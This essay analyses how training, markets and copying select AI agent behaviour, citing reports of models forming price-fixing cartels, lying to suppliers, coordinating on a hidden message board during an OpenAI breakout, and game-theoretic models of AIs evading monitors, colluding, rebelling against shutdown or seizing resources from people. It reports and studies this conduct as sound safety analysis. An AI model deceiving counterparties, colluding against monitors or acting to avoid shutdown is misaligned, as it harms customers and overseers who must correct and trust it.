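Opus 5 joined cartels that Opus 5.5 refused to join, and Mythos 5 made peace where Opus 4.6 fought until time ran out. Which of these behaviours become common depends on selection, which is any process where some kinds of agent multiply because of how they behave.

Selection acts on AI agents in three ways. In training, a company repeatedly adjusts a model towards behaviour that scores well. In the market, customers choose between AI products, and developers withdraw those that few people use. People also copy successful agents, for example by reusing the prompt of an agent that bargained well. Agents that controlled money and computing power might one day pay for their own copies. These pressures can conflict, since lying could help an agent score well in training but lose it customers.

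### What competitive training did to Claude

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. The company then found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of the next model, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8.

In Andon Labs' vending-machine tests, recent Claude models had formed price-fixing cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often than the earlier models. The Cooperative AI Foundation later wrote that the bad behaviours had disappeared, which overlooks the price-fixing.

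Opus 4.8 was also a much worse trader. The table shows final balances after a simulated year of running a machine alone, at two settings for how much the model reasons.

| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 had weaker results because it was easier to scam and worse at bargaining.

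The missing training may not explain the whole gap. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its working memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget more. Its balance was 73 per cent below Opus 4.7's at maximum effort, but only 27 per cent below at high effort.

It is also unclear which part of the training made Opus 4.7 dishonest, because Anthropic removed the business training and the resistance training together. Anthropic's account mentions dishonesty but not cartels, and it is the Cooperative AI Foundation that makes the link to cartels.

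Some of the misconduct returned two weeks later in Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock, and falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted less. Anthropic does not say what in training might have caused this. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of effort, so an agent can become more dishonest without becoming better at business.

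Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers pressed it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect a behaviour rather than how much harm it does. Mild deception and unspoken price-fixing are harder to spot than outright fraud. One evaluation cannot establish that explanation, but we would expect this pattern if training penalised only the misconduct that graders noticed.

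A good result in one test may also be a poor guide to results in another. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 called it "our most aligned model to date" on an audit in which other AI models probe its behaviour. TechFeed notes that Andon Labs published its results five days later. In those results, Opus 5 took part in a cartel in every game. If a company selects models mainly by its own audit, their conduct in markets can get worse without the company noticing.

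### Why protection can turn into exploitation

Anthropic's experience suggests that an agent loses its user's money if it has never learned to resist being cheated, but that learning to resist may teach it to cheat others.

Suppose Ana's agent buys bicycles from many sellers, and one in five is dishonest. The agent gains $20 from each honest seller if it bargains honestly, and $25 if it invents a rival offer. It loses $40 to each dishonest seller unless it is wary enough to walk away.

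| Ana's agent | Average gain per seller |
|---|---|
| Honest and trusting | $8 |
| Honest and wary | $16 |
| Dishonest and wary | $20 |

Training that rewards only profit pushes the agent towards the bottom row. Of the $12 improvement, $8 comes from wariness, which hurts no honest seller, and $4 from lying. The profit figure does not distinguish between the two. This fits the experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, in which a model trained only on its own gains became less honest although nobody rewarded lying itself.

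Ana's agent would do best to be honest and wary if each lie cost it more than $5 on average. A trainer who catches one lie in four would have to deduct more than $20 for each lie caught. But the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that adding an AI grader to catch bad behaviour will not be enough. As long as the behaviour earns a high reward, models are under pressure to do it more subtly, or to collude to hide it from the grader. The foundation also suggests that agents trained to resist outside influence may hold on to their current goal more firmly, which would make them harder for people to correct.

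Training agents to cooperate has its own risks. OpenAI believes training its agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to one another in the July 2026 breakout, when they shared a hidden message board. Deference helps a team with a legitimate task, but it also makes collusion easier. A company could instead reward each agent for its own contribution to the team, but then agents would have a reason to exaggerate what they did or let others do the work.

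The dilemma may be partly avoidable. In May, Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve the model's business skills while keeping its behaviour ethical. By September, Opus 5.5 was refusing every cartel and still earning about $8,100 in competition, but it still lied by inventing supplier prices.

### What customers reward

Ana might keep an agent that lies to Ben, because she gets the money and he bears the loss. She would drop an agent that cheated her, but only if she noticed. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices than people with stronger ones, but rated their deals just as fair. Customers therefore can't be relied on to drop agents that harm them, and they have little reason to drop agents that harm somebody else.

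Published scores can make this worse. A company that used the balances above to choose a purchasing agent would pick Opus 4.7 over Opus 4.8, but the balances don't show how either model treated its suppliers.

Exploitation can also hurt the agent that does it. In the MIT negotiation contest, other agents often walked away from the ruthless "Art of the Deal" agent, and Fable 5 finished last in the arena despite starting all the cartels. Markets favour honest agents when participants can recognise a cheat and deal with someone else instead.

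As agents take over more of the buying, they will increasingly decide which other agents are rewarded or punished. Anthropic expects some institutions to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper than people. Buyers' agents could check a seller's record more thoroughly than Ana would, but they currently have few shared records to check.

### Natural selection or domestication?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to produce AIs that act against human interests. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he points out that evolution requires only that individuals vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some leave more successors than others. AI systems can meet all three conditions.

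According to Hendrycks, competition among companies and among armies will reward AIs that take over human roles, gain influence and deceive when deception works. Developers that hold back for safety will lose ground to those that do not. The resulting AIs would be selfish in the biological sense, meaning they spread at the expense of others, whatever they think or feel.

Natural selection has also produced cooperation, through kinship and the exchange of favours. Hendrycks doubts that either would protect people, because AIs resemble each other more than they resemble us, and very capable AIs might gain little by exchanging favours with humans. He does not regard harm to people as inevitable, and suggests designing AIs' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

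The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that the evolution of AI is closer to domestication than to natural selection. People choose which AIs to develop further, and they can choose traits such as docility and obedience. The more human foresight guides evolution, the less it resembles natural selection, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AIs. But they agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

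Opus 4.8 is good evidence for the domestication view. Anthropic noticed a bad trait, removed the training that contributed to it, and released a model that made less money. Selection for profit alone would have kept that training. But the trait partly returned in Fable 5, which shows that developers' control over a trait is imprecise even when they are trying to remove it.

Domestication also serves the breeder, whose interests may differ from everyone else's. People have bred dogs to fight as well as to herd sheep. A shop that profits from a cartel has a reason to choose an agent that colludes. I find Boudry and Friederich convincing about who controls selection today, but less so about whether that control protects everyone.

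People can also accidentally select for AI agents that hide well. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that any process that removes rogue groups of agents favours those that are hardest to remove. OpenAI once cleared its agents' message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Repeated clean-ups would tend to leave the most persistent and best-hidden groups.

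### When misaligned agents spread

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) calculates how strong human control must be to keep selfish AIs from taking over. In this formal model, each variant of AI multiplies in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves a share *x* of its resources to humans and keeps 1 − *x*. A misaligned variant leaves nothing, but monitors detect it with probability *q* and then remove a fraction *σ* of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − *σq*.

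The misaligned variant spreads if it keeps more than the aligned one, so if

*σq* < *x*.

Suppose aligned variants leave humans 20 per cent of their resources, and misaligned variants lose half of theirs if detected. If monitors detect 30 per cent of misaligned variants, those variants lose 15 per cent of their resources on average. They keep 85 per cent while aligned variants keep 80 per cent, so the misaligned variants spread. To stop them, monitors would have to detect more than 40 per cent.

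Misaligned variants would take over gradually. With these numbers, the ratio of misaligned to aligned variants grows by about 6 per cent in each round of copying, so misaligned variants would need about 76 rounds to go from 1 per cent of the population to half. That would take less than three months if agents copied themselves daily, or about 76 years if each round were a yearly model release.

More generous AIs are harder to protect with penalties. If aligned variants left humans a share of 0.6, a penalty of 0.5 could not keep out selfish competitors even if monitors caught every one.

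#### When the monitors are AIs too

The danger grows if people use AIs from the same population as monitors, because misaligned monitors may not report other misaligned AIs. Mohseni assumes that the detection rate falls in proportion to the share of AIs that are misaligned. In the table, the detection rate starts at 0.8 when almost every AI is aligned, and the penalty is again one half.

| Misaligned share of AIs | Detection | Average penalty | Misaligned variants keep | Aligned variants keep |
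|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Misaligned variants die out below a tipping point of 1 − 0.2/(0.5 × 0.8), or 50 per cent, and take over above it. If the monitors began with a detection rate of 0.5, the tipping point would fall to 20 per cent.

Misaligned variants might take a long time to reach 50 per cent through gradual copying, but a software update could get them there overnight. If most agents and monitors ran on one model, a new version with a hidden flaw could change them all at once. For a similar reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends using monitors from a different family of models. If outside monitors kept a detection rate of 0.8, the average penalty in the example would stay at 0.4, and misaligned variants would die out however common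 they had become.

#### How far the result applies

Mohseni's condition describes agents whose numbers depend on the resources they keep, but today a model spreads mainly because a company trains it and customers pay for it. The result still applies if we count the decisions of developers and customers as penalties, as Mohseni does, because a misaligned model can lose resources when its developer retires it or its customers leave.

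The condition leaves out rewards for good behaviour. Suppose customers gave aligned variants an extra 0.1 in resources because they preferred dealing with them. Aligned variants would then have 0.90, more than the 0.85 that misaligned variants keep when monitors catch 30 per cent of them. Domestication works in roughly this way, since people feed the animals they find useful. For this to work with AIs, people must keep control of enough resources to make the reward worth having.

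Small departures from alignment may be more dangerous than complete selfishness. By the same arithmetic, monitors must detect about 12 per cent of variants that leave humans 0.15 instead of 0.2, compared with 40 per cent of variants that leave nothing, but a small shortfall is much harder to notice. A series of such steps could reduce the human share to almost nothing.

### Can cooperation evolve too?

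Cheats do badly with each other, so selection does not always favour them. In the weekly bicycle trade, for example, suppose a point next week is worth 0.9 points today. Some agents always cheat, while others, called reciprocators, honour every deal until their partner cheats. Each agent meets a partner at random and keeps trading with it.

| Agent | Total with a reciprocator | Total with a cheat |
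|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 30 | 9 |
| Cheat | 14 | 10 |

If reciprocators make up a share *p* of the population, they average 9 + 21*p* points and cheats average 10 + 4*p*, so reciprocators do better once *p* exceeds 1/17, or about 6 per cent. A small group of reciprocators can therefore take over a population of cheats, though a single one would fail. If a point next week is worth only 0.6 points today, reciprocators need to make up half the population before they can spread.

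In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether something similar happens with language models. Their agents played a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. The recipient gives nothing back, so giving makes sense only if others later treat generous agents better. To make this possible, donors could see how the recipient had recently behaved. The most successful agents in each generation survived, and newcomers wrote their own strategies after seeing the survivors'.

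In the experiment, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much richer than societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than societies of GPT-4o agents. Allowing agents to pay to punish others helped only the Claude societies. Even with the same model, some societies became far more cooperative than others. All three models are now old. Each society also contained copies of only one model, so the experiment did not show whether generous agents could survive among selfish strangers.

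In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Successful players became more common in the next round. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, so they did very badly among hostile opponents. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against cheats, and Anthropic's were the most willing to restore cooperation after a betrayal. Unconditional cooperation did badly when enough players cheated, but cooperation combined with retaliation could last.

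Training can also produce cooperation. Weis and colleagues found this with small networks, though their agents cooperated because each was vulnerable to the other. Anthropic calls for training environments with the kinds of social pressure under which humans evolved.

However, agents that evolve to cooperate with each other may still exploit everyone else. The donor game has no outsiders to harm, but in real markets, cooperation between sellers' agents can harm customers. Suppose every town has three shops selling bicycle locks, as in the earlier example. In some towns, the shops' agents keep their promises to hold the price at $20, and each shop makes $333 a week. In the others, the agents undercut each other until the shops make almost nothing. If shopkeepers everywhere copy the most profitable agents, the agents that keep their promises will spread from town to town, and buyers in each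 new town will pay about $1,000 more a week.

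## Would rival AIs side with people or with each other?

Buyers lose money when sellers' agents keep their promises to each other, so people may be better off if AIs are rivals. Some writers hope this will remain true even if AIs become far more capable than humans and don't care about human interests. Each AI would want allies against the others, and people could offer their help to whichever AI treated them best.

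### The hopeful argument

The argument has four premises:

1. AIs with different goals cannot fully trust each other, because each would gain by cheating the others.
2. Each AI therefore wants partners that will help it against its rivals.
3. Humans have something to offer. They run the power stations, chip factories and courts, and they own most of what an AI might want to buy.
4. Humans can therefore choose between AIs and demand good terms.

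Each premise of the argument that rival AIs would side with people is open to doubt. Different goals don't rule out a deal between AIs, since a buyer and a seller want opposite prices and still trade. An AI that needs a partner may find another AI more useful than a person, and people may not always have something to offer. People get good terms only if the AIs bid against each other.

Suppose several AIs want a town's electricity. Each week's supply is worth $100 to any of them, and the town would sell it for as little as $20. If the AIs compete, they bid the price up to almost $100 and the town gains nearly $80 a week. If they all agree to offer only $20, they share the $80 and the town gains nothing. The arithmetic is the same as for the bicycle-lock cartel, except that the buyers collude instead of the sellers. Among *n* AIs, the agreement can hold if *δ*, the weight each AI puts on the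 future, is at least 1 − 1/*n*, so twenty AIs need a *δ* of at least 0.95.

### How the threat of leaving restrains an AI

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers an AI that can take things by force, gives no weight to human welfare, and wants zinc, which humans own. If people can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than putting up with it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. Each AI can take what it likes in its own area and nothing in its rivals' areas. People can respond to theft by moving some of their zinc production to a rival's area.

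In each period the local AI can steal all the zinc, buy it, or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing, *T* what it gets by skimming, and *s* what it gets in each later period once people have left. If people leave for good after a theft, stealing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*) in total, and skimming for ever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*). The AI does at least as well by skimming if

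*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

Suppose stealing brings in 100 tonnes once, skimming brings in 30 tonnes a year, and the AI gets 10 tonnes a year after people leave. The threshold for *δ* is then 70/90, or about 0.78. At a *δ* of 0.9, skimming is worth 300 tonnes and stealing 190. At 0.5, skimming is worth 60 and stealing 110, so the AI steals.

The result holds only if enough people can leave. If the AI could still take 28 tonnes a year after they left, the threshold would rise to 0.97. If it could take 30, it would steal no matter how patient it was. Skilled workers and money can move fairly easily, but mines and power stations cannot.

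The AI must also let people leave. East Germany built the Berlin Wall to stop its people from leaving, and an AI too strong for any government to punish could probably close a border too.

People also need a better AI to go to. Thompson assumes that a rival would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. Rivals might take less to attract more people, but they could also agree on a common rate, as the shops agreed on the price of locks.

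Rivalry can make theft more attractive. Suppose an AI with a *δ* of 0.95 has a 30 per cent chance each year of losing its area to a rival. It should value next year's zinc at 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67 of this year's. That is below the 0.78 threshold, so it would steal everything while it could.

Even if all goes well, people don't get good terms. The AI never buys the zinc, because it gets more by skimming. People lose 30 tonnes a year and get nothing in return, which is parasitism, though milder than outright robbery.

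#### When people cannot leave

If the AIs collude, or one AI dominates the rest, people have no rival AI to switch to. Thompson argues that a patient AI would still tax people rather than take everything, because people who lose all their zinc have no reason to produce more. The condition is the same as for skimming, except that output falls because people stop working rather than because they leave. Thompson expects AIs to be patient, since software can have backups and no natural lifespan.

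In Thompson's last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough zinc to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose a delivery of zinc is worth 10 points to the AI, and spending its effort elsewhere is worth 6. It pays in advance if it values a point received on delivery at 0.6 points or more today. If it could get 9.5 points elsewhere, the threshold would be 0.95, and if it could get more than 10, it would not buy at all.

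Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But an outcome can avoid this and still be bad for people. Thompson accepts that a patient AI might enslave people, and expects it to feed and educate them only as far as that made them more productive. All these restraints on theft also depend on the AI wanting something people produce.

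### Could AIs make agreements that people cannot join?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks superintelligent AIs would side with each other rather than compete for human partners. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people could not join agreements between such AIs, partly because they cannot reason reliably about the AIs' code. He thinks the obvious equilibrium for twenty superintelligences with different goals would be to "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

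In his example, people set two AIs against each other. One designs tiny machines and secretly wants staples, while the other checks the designs for danger and secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a strong reason to accept.

People could compete with the designer by rewarding the checker for reporting the plot. Suppose they offer it 5 points to report, and the designer promises it 50 to keep quiet. If the checker is sure that people will deliver, reporting is its better choice only if it thinks the designer has less than a 10 per cent chance of delivering. Distrust between the AIs therefore helps people much more when it is nearly complete than when it is moderate.

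Yudkowsky asserts this equilibrium without deriving it. When agents can read each other's code, many equilibria are possible, and in some of them an AI could side with people. But his claim is about superintelligences, so the current difficulty of checking which code an agent will run may not protect people for long.

#### Rivals that combine against a weaker party

Powerful rivals can combine against someone weaker without reading each other's code. European powers had fought each other for centuries, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African representatives present. In 1900, eight rival powers sent a joint force to China to put down the Boxer uprising. By the end of 1914, most of them were fighting on opposing sides in the First World War.

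One explanation is that the strong talk to each other more than they talk to the weak. Suppose people offer one AI $10 to help them against a second AI, which would lose $30 as a result. If the second AI finds out, it can offer the first AI $15 to stay out. Both AIs are then better off than if the first had taken the $10. To win, people would have to offer more than the $30 the second AI would lose. They would also have to bargain quickly, because AIs might exchange thousands of offers while people were discussing one.

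Rivalry between stronger powers has also sometimes protected a weaker one. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British Burma and French Indochina, partly because each empire preferred a neutral neighbour to a border with the other. But Siam had no part in the 1896 agreement in which Britain and France promised to respect the centre of the country, and it gave up territory to both. If rival AIs treated people the same way, humanity might survive but have little say in the terms.

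The colonial analogy is weakest on what each side controlled at the start. Today's AIs run on chips and electricity that people supply, whereas the colonial powers did not depend on African states to keep their ships running. AIs also start out among people, who can inspect, retrain or switch off the current ones.

### Why an alliance of AIs might fail

Large coalitions are hard to keep together when the members want different things. Suppose three parties can divide 12 points, and any two of them can decide the split. If the first two take 6 each, the third can offer one of them 7 and keep 5. The party now left out can then offer the third more than 5. Whatever the split, somebody can gain by breaking it. If the three parties are people and two rival AIs, people can break up an alliance between the AIs this way. But either AI can do the same to an alliance between people and its rival, and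 people don't have this power if the AIs can act without their agreement.

A secret plot also fails if a single member reports it. If twenty AIs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of telling people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the twenty are copies of one model and all decide alike, the chance is only 5 per cent. Having AIs that reason differently therefore protects people much more than having many AIs.

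Some AIs would also have reasons to oppose a takeover. An AI that makes money for its company under existing laws could lose everything if a military AI overthrew those laws. AIs even partly aligned with human interests would have a further reason to resist. The hopeful argument therefore holds even if AIs trust each other somewhat, as long as some of them prefer the present order to whatever the plotters would put in its place.

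The size of this opposition could decide whether an AI rebels. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when a single AI gains by seizing control from people who might shut it down. Suppose the AI earns 1 point per period, values each period's points 1 per cent less than the previous period's, and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown each period. Staying under human control is then worth about 50 points. Seizing control is worth 99 points minus whatever the AI loses in the confrontation, so it rebels if that loss is below about 49 points. A rival AI could increase the loss by helping people defend themselves or reduce it by joining the rebellion.

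This calculation assumes that a rebellion always succeeds. Saklakov notes that two misaligned AIs might cooperate against humans or compete with each other, and leaves that case open.

### What competition can and cannot raise

Even if the AIs never collude, there is a limit to what people can charge them for help. In Mohseni's formal model, several AIs that do not care about humans bid for human cooperation, and people can work with only one. Suppose each AI can produce 100 units with human help and 40 without it. It will pay up to 60 units for the help, because that leaves it with 40, the amount it could produce alone. Competition between two or more bidders raises the price to 60 but no higher.

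| What an AI can produce without people | Most that people can get |
|---|---|
| 40 | 60 |
| 80 | 20 |
| 95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 |

A hundred AIs bidding for what humans supply would pay no more than two would. As Mohseni puts it, competition sets the price of what humans supply but does not create demand for it. Competition therefore helps people most while AIs still depend on them. The result also assumes that the price is high enough to sustain the people and institutions that do the work.

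Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Ten copies might then bid no more than one would alone. The number of independent bidders is therefore a better measure of competition than the number of AIs.

People compete with each other too. Suppose two towns can each supply help worth 60 units to an AI, and each would have 10 units without a deal. If one asks for 30, the other can ask for 29, and they undercut each other until both ask for only 10. Mohseni proves that when any of several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each ends up with only what it would have had without a deal.

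The towns could agree not to undercut each other, but they would find it harder to keep such an agreement than the AIs would. By the cartel formula, 20 AIs need a *δ* of 0.95 to hold the price down, while 1,000 towns need 0.999 to hold it up. The AIs may also be able to change their offers much faster, which would raise their *δ*.

A group that controls something nobody else can supply, such as the most advanced chips, avoids this problem. But that group then has the leverage, and everyone else has to hope it shares the benefits.

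### Do today's AIs favour other AIs?

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of AI favouritism, and it concerns AI-written text. The team asked language models to choose between two options in each of 109 pairs of products, 100 pairs of academic papers and 250 pairs of films. Both options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a language model. The team showed each pair in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever text came first.

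Thirteen research assistants made the same kinds of choices without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often people and models chose the option GPT-4 had described.

| Type of item | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

People preferred the AI descriptions less often than the models did, and for products they mostly preferred the human text. This suggests that the AI descriptions were not simply better. Poor human writing is also an unlikely explanation for the models' preference. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a response to a commentary on the study, points out that the human texts came from real shops, papers and Wikipedia, and that experts typically write product descriptions and papers.

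The exact figures may not be reliable, because only six people judged each type of item. The gap also disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries, which people chose 57 per cent of the time and models 56 per cent. All five models in the study, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old.

The preference could still cost people money. Suppose Ben writes his own advertisement and a neighbour with an identical bicycle has an AI write one. If Ana's agent behaved like the models in the study, it would choose the neighbour's bicycle about 89 times in 100. Ben could have an AI write his too, but if he had to pay for it, he would be paying what Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax".

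These results don't show that the models were loyal to other AIs, because nobody told them who had written the texts and they may simply have liked a familiar style. According to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, a model that screens job applicants may favour résumés it wrote itself over those written by people or by competing AI systems. Such a preference would divide AIs from each other as well as from people.

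#### Whose mistakes do models copy?

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested how models respond when they are told who the other participants are. The researchers gave 12 openly available models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The table shows how often a model switched from its own answer to the wrong one, depending on how the researchers described the participants.

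| Description of the other participants | Model adopted their wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Human participants | 11.8% |
| Models from the same family | 16.4% |
| GPT models, from a different family | 6.9% |

The models followed other AI assistants somewhat more than unlabelled participants. They did not clearly discount humans, since the drop from 13.3 to 11.8 per cent could easily be chance, but they did discount a different family of AI models. These results fit the first premise of the hopeful argument better than they fit an alliance of all AIs against people.

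Soffer and colleagues suggest two explanations for the result with humans. Companies train models to defer to people, and this training may outweigh any distrust of outsiders. Or the models may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human, so the label changed nothing. The group labels affected models less than they affect people. In a classic experiment, people followed a wrong majority 58 per cent of the time when it came from their own group and 8 per cent when it came from another. Most of the effects in models also disappeared when they reasoned step by step before answering, and copying a wrong answer in a quiz is very different from choosing an ally.

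#### Do AIs understand each other better?

AIs could find it easier to join forces with each other if they communicate more easily with each other than with people. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that people develop shared ways of describing things with other people, and language models do so with other models, but people and models do this poorly together. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use short descriptions and analogies, as people do, its exchanges with people became more accurate and as short as those between two people. People still rated human partners higher on every question in the exit survey. Part of the communication gap therefore depends on how developers instruct a model, though better instructions won't make people as fast as software.

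Agents have also acted together against the wishes of the people in charge, as in the OpenAI breakout of July 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation knew of no evidence that any of OpenAI's agents had tried to report or stop the others. It said Anthropic's agents had also coordinated without permission, during security testing. OpenAI's agents shared a modest goal, getting the answers to their test, so their conduct is weak evidence about what AIs with conflicting goals would do.

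### Whom do people side with?

People can use rivalry between AIs only if they are willing to make alliances with some of them. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested how people treat a partner they believe to be an AI. Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds, and any two players could settle the split. All 2,234 players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. Players saw the others' labels but did not know their own.

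In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less than those labelled human. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Their two-person deals were with the other "human" 62.9 per cent of the time. Most of the earnings gap came from worse terms rather than exclusion. All three players took part in over half of all agreements, although any two could have left out the third.

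This bias could help people stay united when an AI tries to buy from whoever asks for the least. It could also drive away a potentially useful AI ally and hurt people who use agents. Describing the AI as acting for a human made little difference to the gap, so Ana might get a worse deal just because her agent is visibly an AI. The players all came from one online sample in the United States, and people elsewhere may behave differently.

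A short conversation can make people much more willing to cooperate with an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI. They cooperated 49 per cent of the time without communication and 84 per cent after a single exchange of messages before the game. With communication, they cooperated with the AI no less than with a human.

But they treated the two differently. When players could talk before every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat against a human and cooperating whatever happened against the AI. Players cooperated so often that the researchers had few chances to see how people would respond to a betrayal. But a person who never retaliates cannot deter an AI from cheating, and Thompson's skimming AI holds back only because it expects people to leave if it takes too much.

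## Can a relationship that benefits both humans and AIs last once AIs are far more capable?

An AI that fears human retaliation has a reason to behave well but may also have a reason to attack first. Even if neither side attacks, people could still end up worse off than before AI. Both problems depend on what each side can gain from the other, which changes as AIs become more capable.

### Why both sides might attack

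*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a game between humanity and an AI whose goals conflict with ours. Each can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, and humanity's attacks include shutting the AI down or retraining it. The first number in each cell is humanity's payoff.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humanity |
|---|---|---|
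| **Humanity attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humanity ignores the AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI ignores humanity, humanity gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the AI. If the AI attacks, humanity gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by ignoring it. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for the AI, so the situation has the same structure as the bicycle exchange, with much more at stake. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

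The payoffs are based on the assumptions that a successful attacker takes over what the loser would have used, that striking first beats defending, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein think current law makes attacks more likely. An AI is its owner's property, so a company can delete a model that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals and replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. Courts and police would support the company, so the AI has a reason to disable them too. Threatening to punish the AI would not deter it, because it already expects to be deleted.

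Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would lead to a different game. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 2,900 instead of 5,000, for example, peace would also be an equilibrium. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape. Their argument covers only AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side, because people can switch off much weaker systems and the most powerful ones "may simply not need anything from humans".

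A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose this right gave an AI 1,500 points when people exploited it and it obeyed, leaving humanity with 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humanity would rather exploit it than leave it alone for 3,000. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 points instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide, and they need at least 4,000 between them to both prefer this arrangement. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because they give something up by respecting it.

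### Can trade make peace worthwhile?

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could make either side pay for breaking the deal. Courts could not enforce an AI's promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would remain if the AI broke it. But they can enforce millions of small deals, all of which would end if AIs attacked humanity.

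In their example, each side earns 3 points per deal. After 1,667 deals, each has earned 5,001 points, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

This calculation gives distant gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of deals needed, but with enough impatience no number is sufficient. If *δ* is again the weight on the future, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. If a point in a year's time is worth 0.9 points today, daily deals are worth about 10,400 points, enough to prevent an attack, while weekly deals are worth only about 1,480. The payoffs are invented, but in any version of the game, future trade has to be worth more than everything an attacker could seize at once.

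Human history gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which studies linking trade to peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. But those studies concern human groups that still had something to sell each other.

### Peace as a stag hunt

Even if trade is worth more than conquest, each side may attack because it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone, so each hunts the stag only if they trust the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their game with contracts has this structure.

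Deep economic interdependence can produce a stag hunt without any new rights. Suppose an AI relies on people to maintain its data centres and supply its raw materials, and people rely on the AI for much of what they produce. War would then destroy more, and the winner would lose a valuable partner.

| | AI attacks | AI keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity attacks** | 500, 500 | 2,000, 0 |
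| **Humanity keeps the peace** | 0, 3,000 | 4,000, 4,000 |

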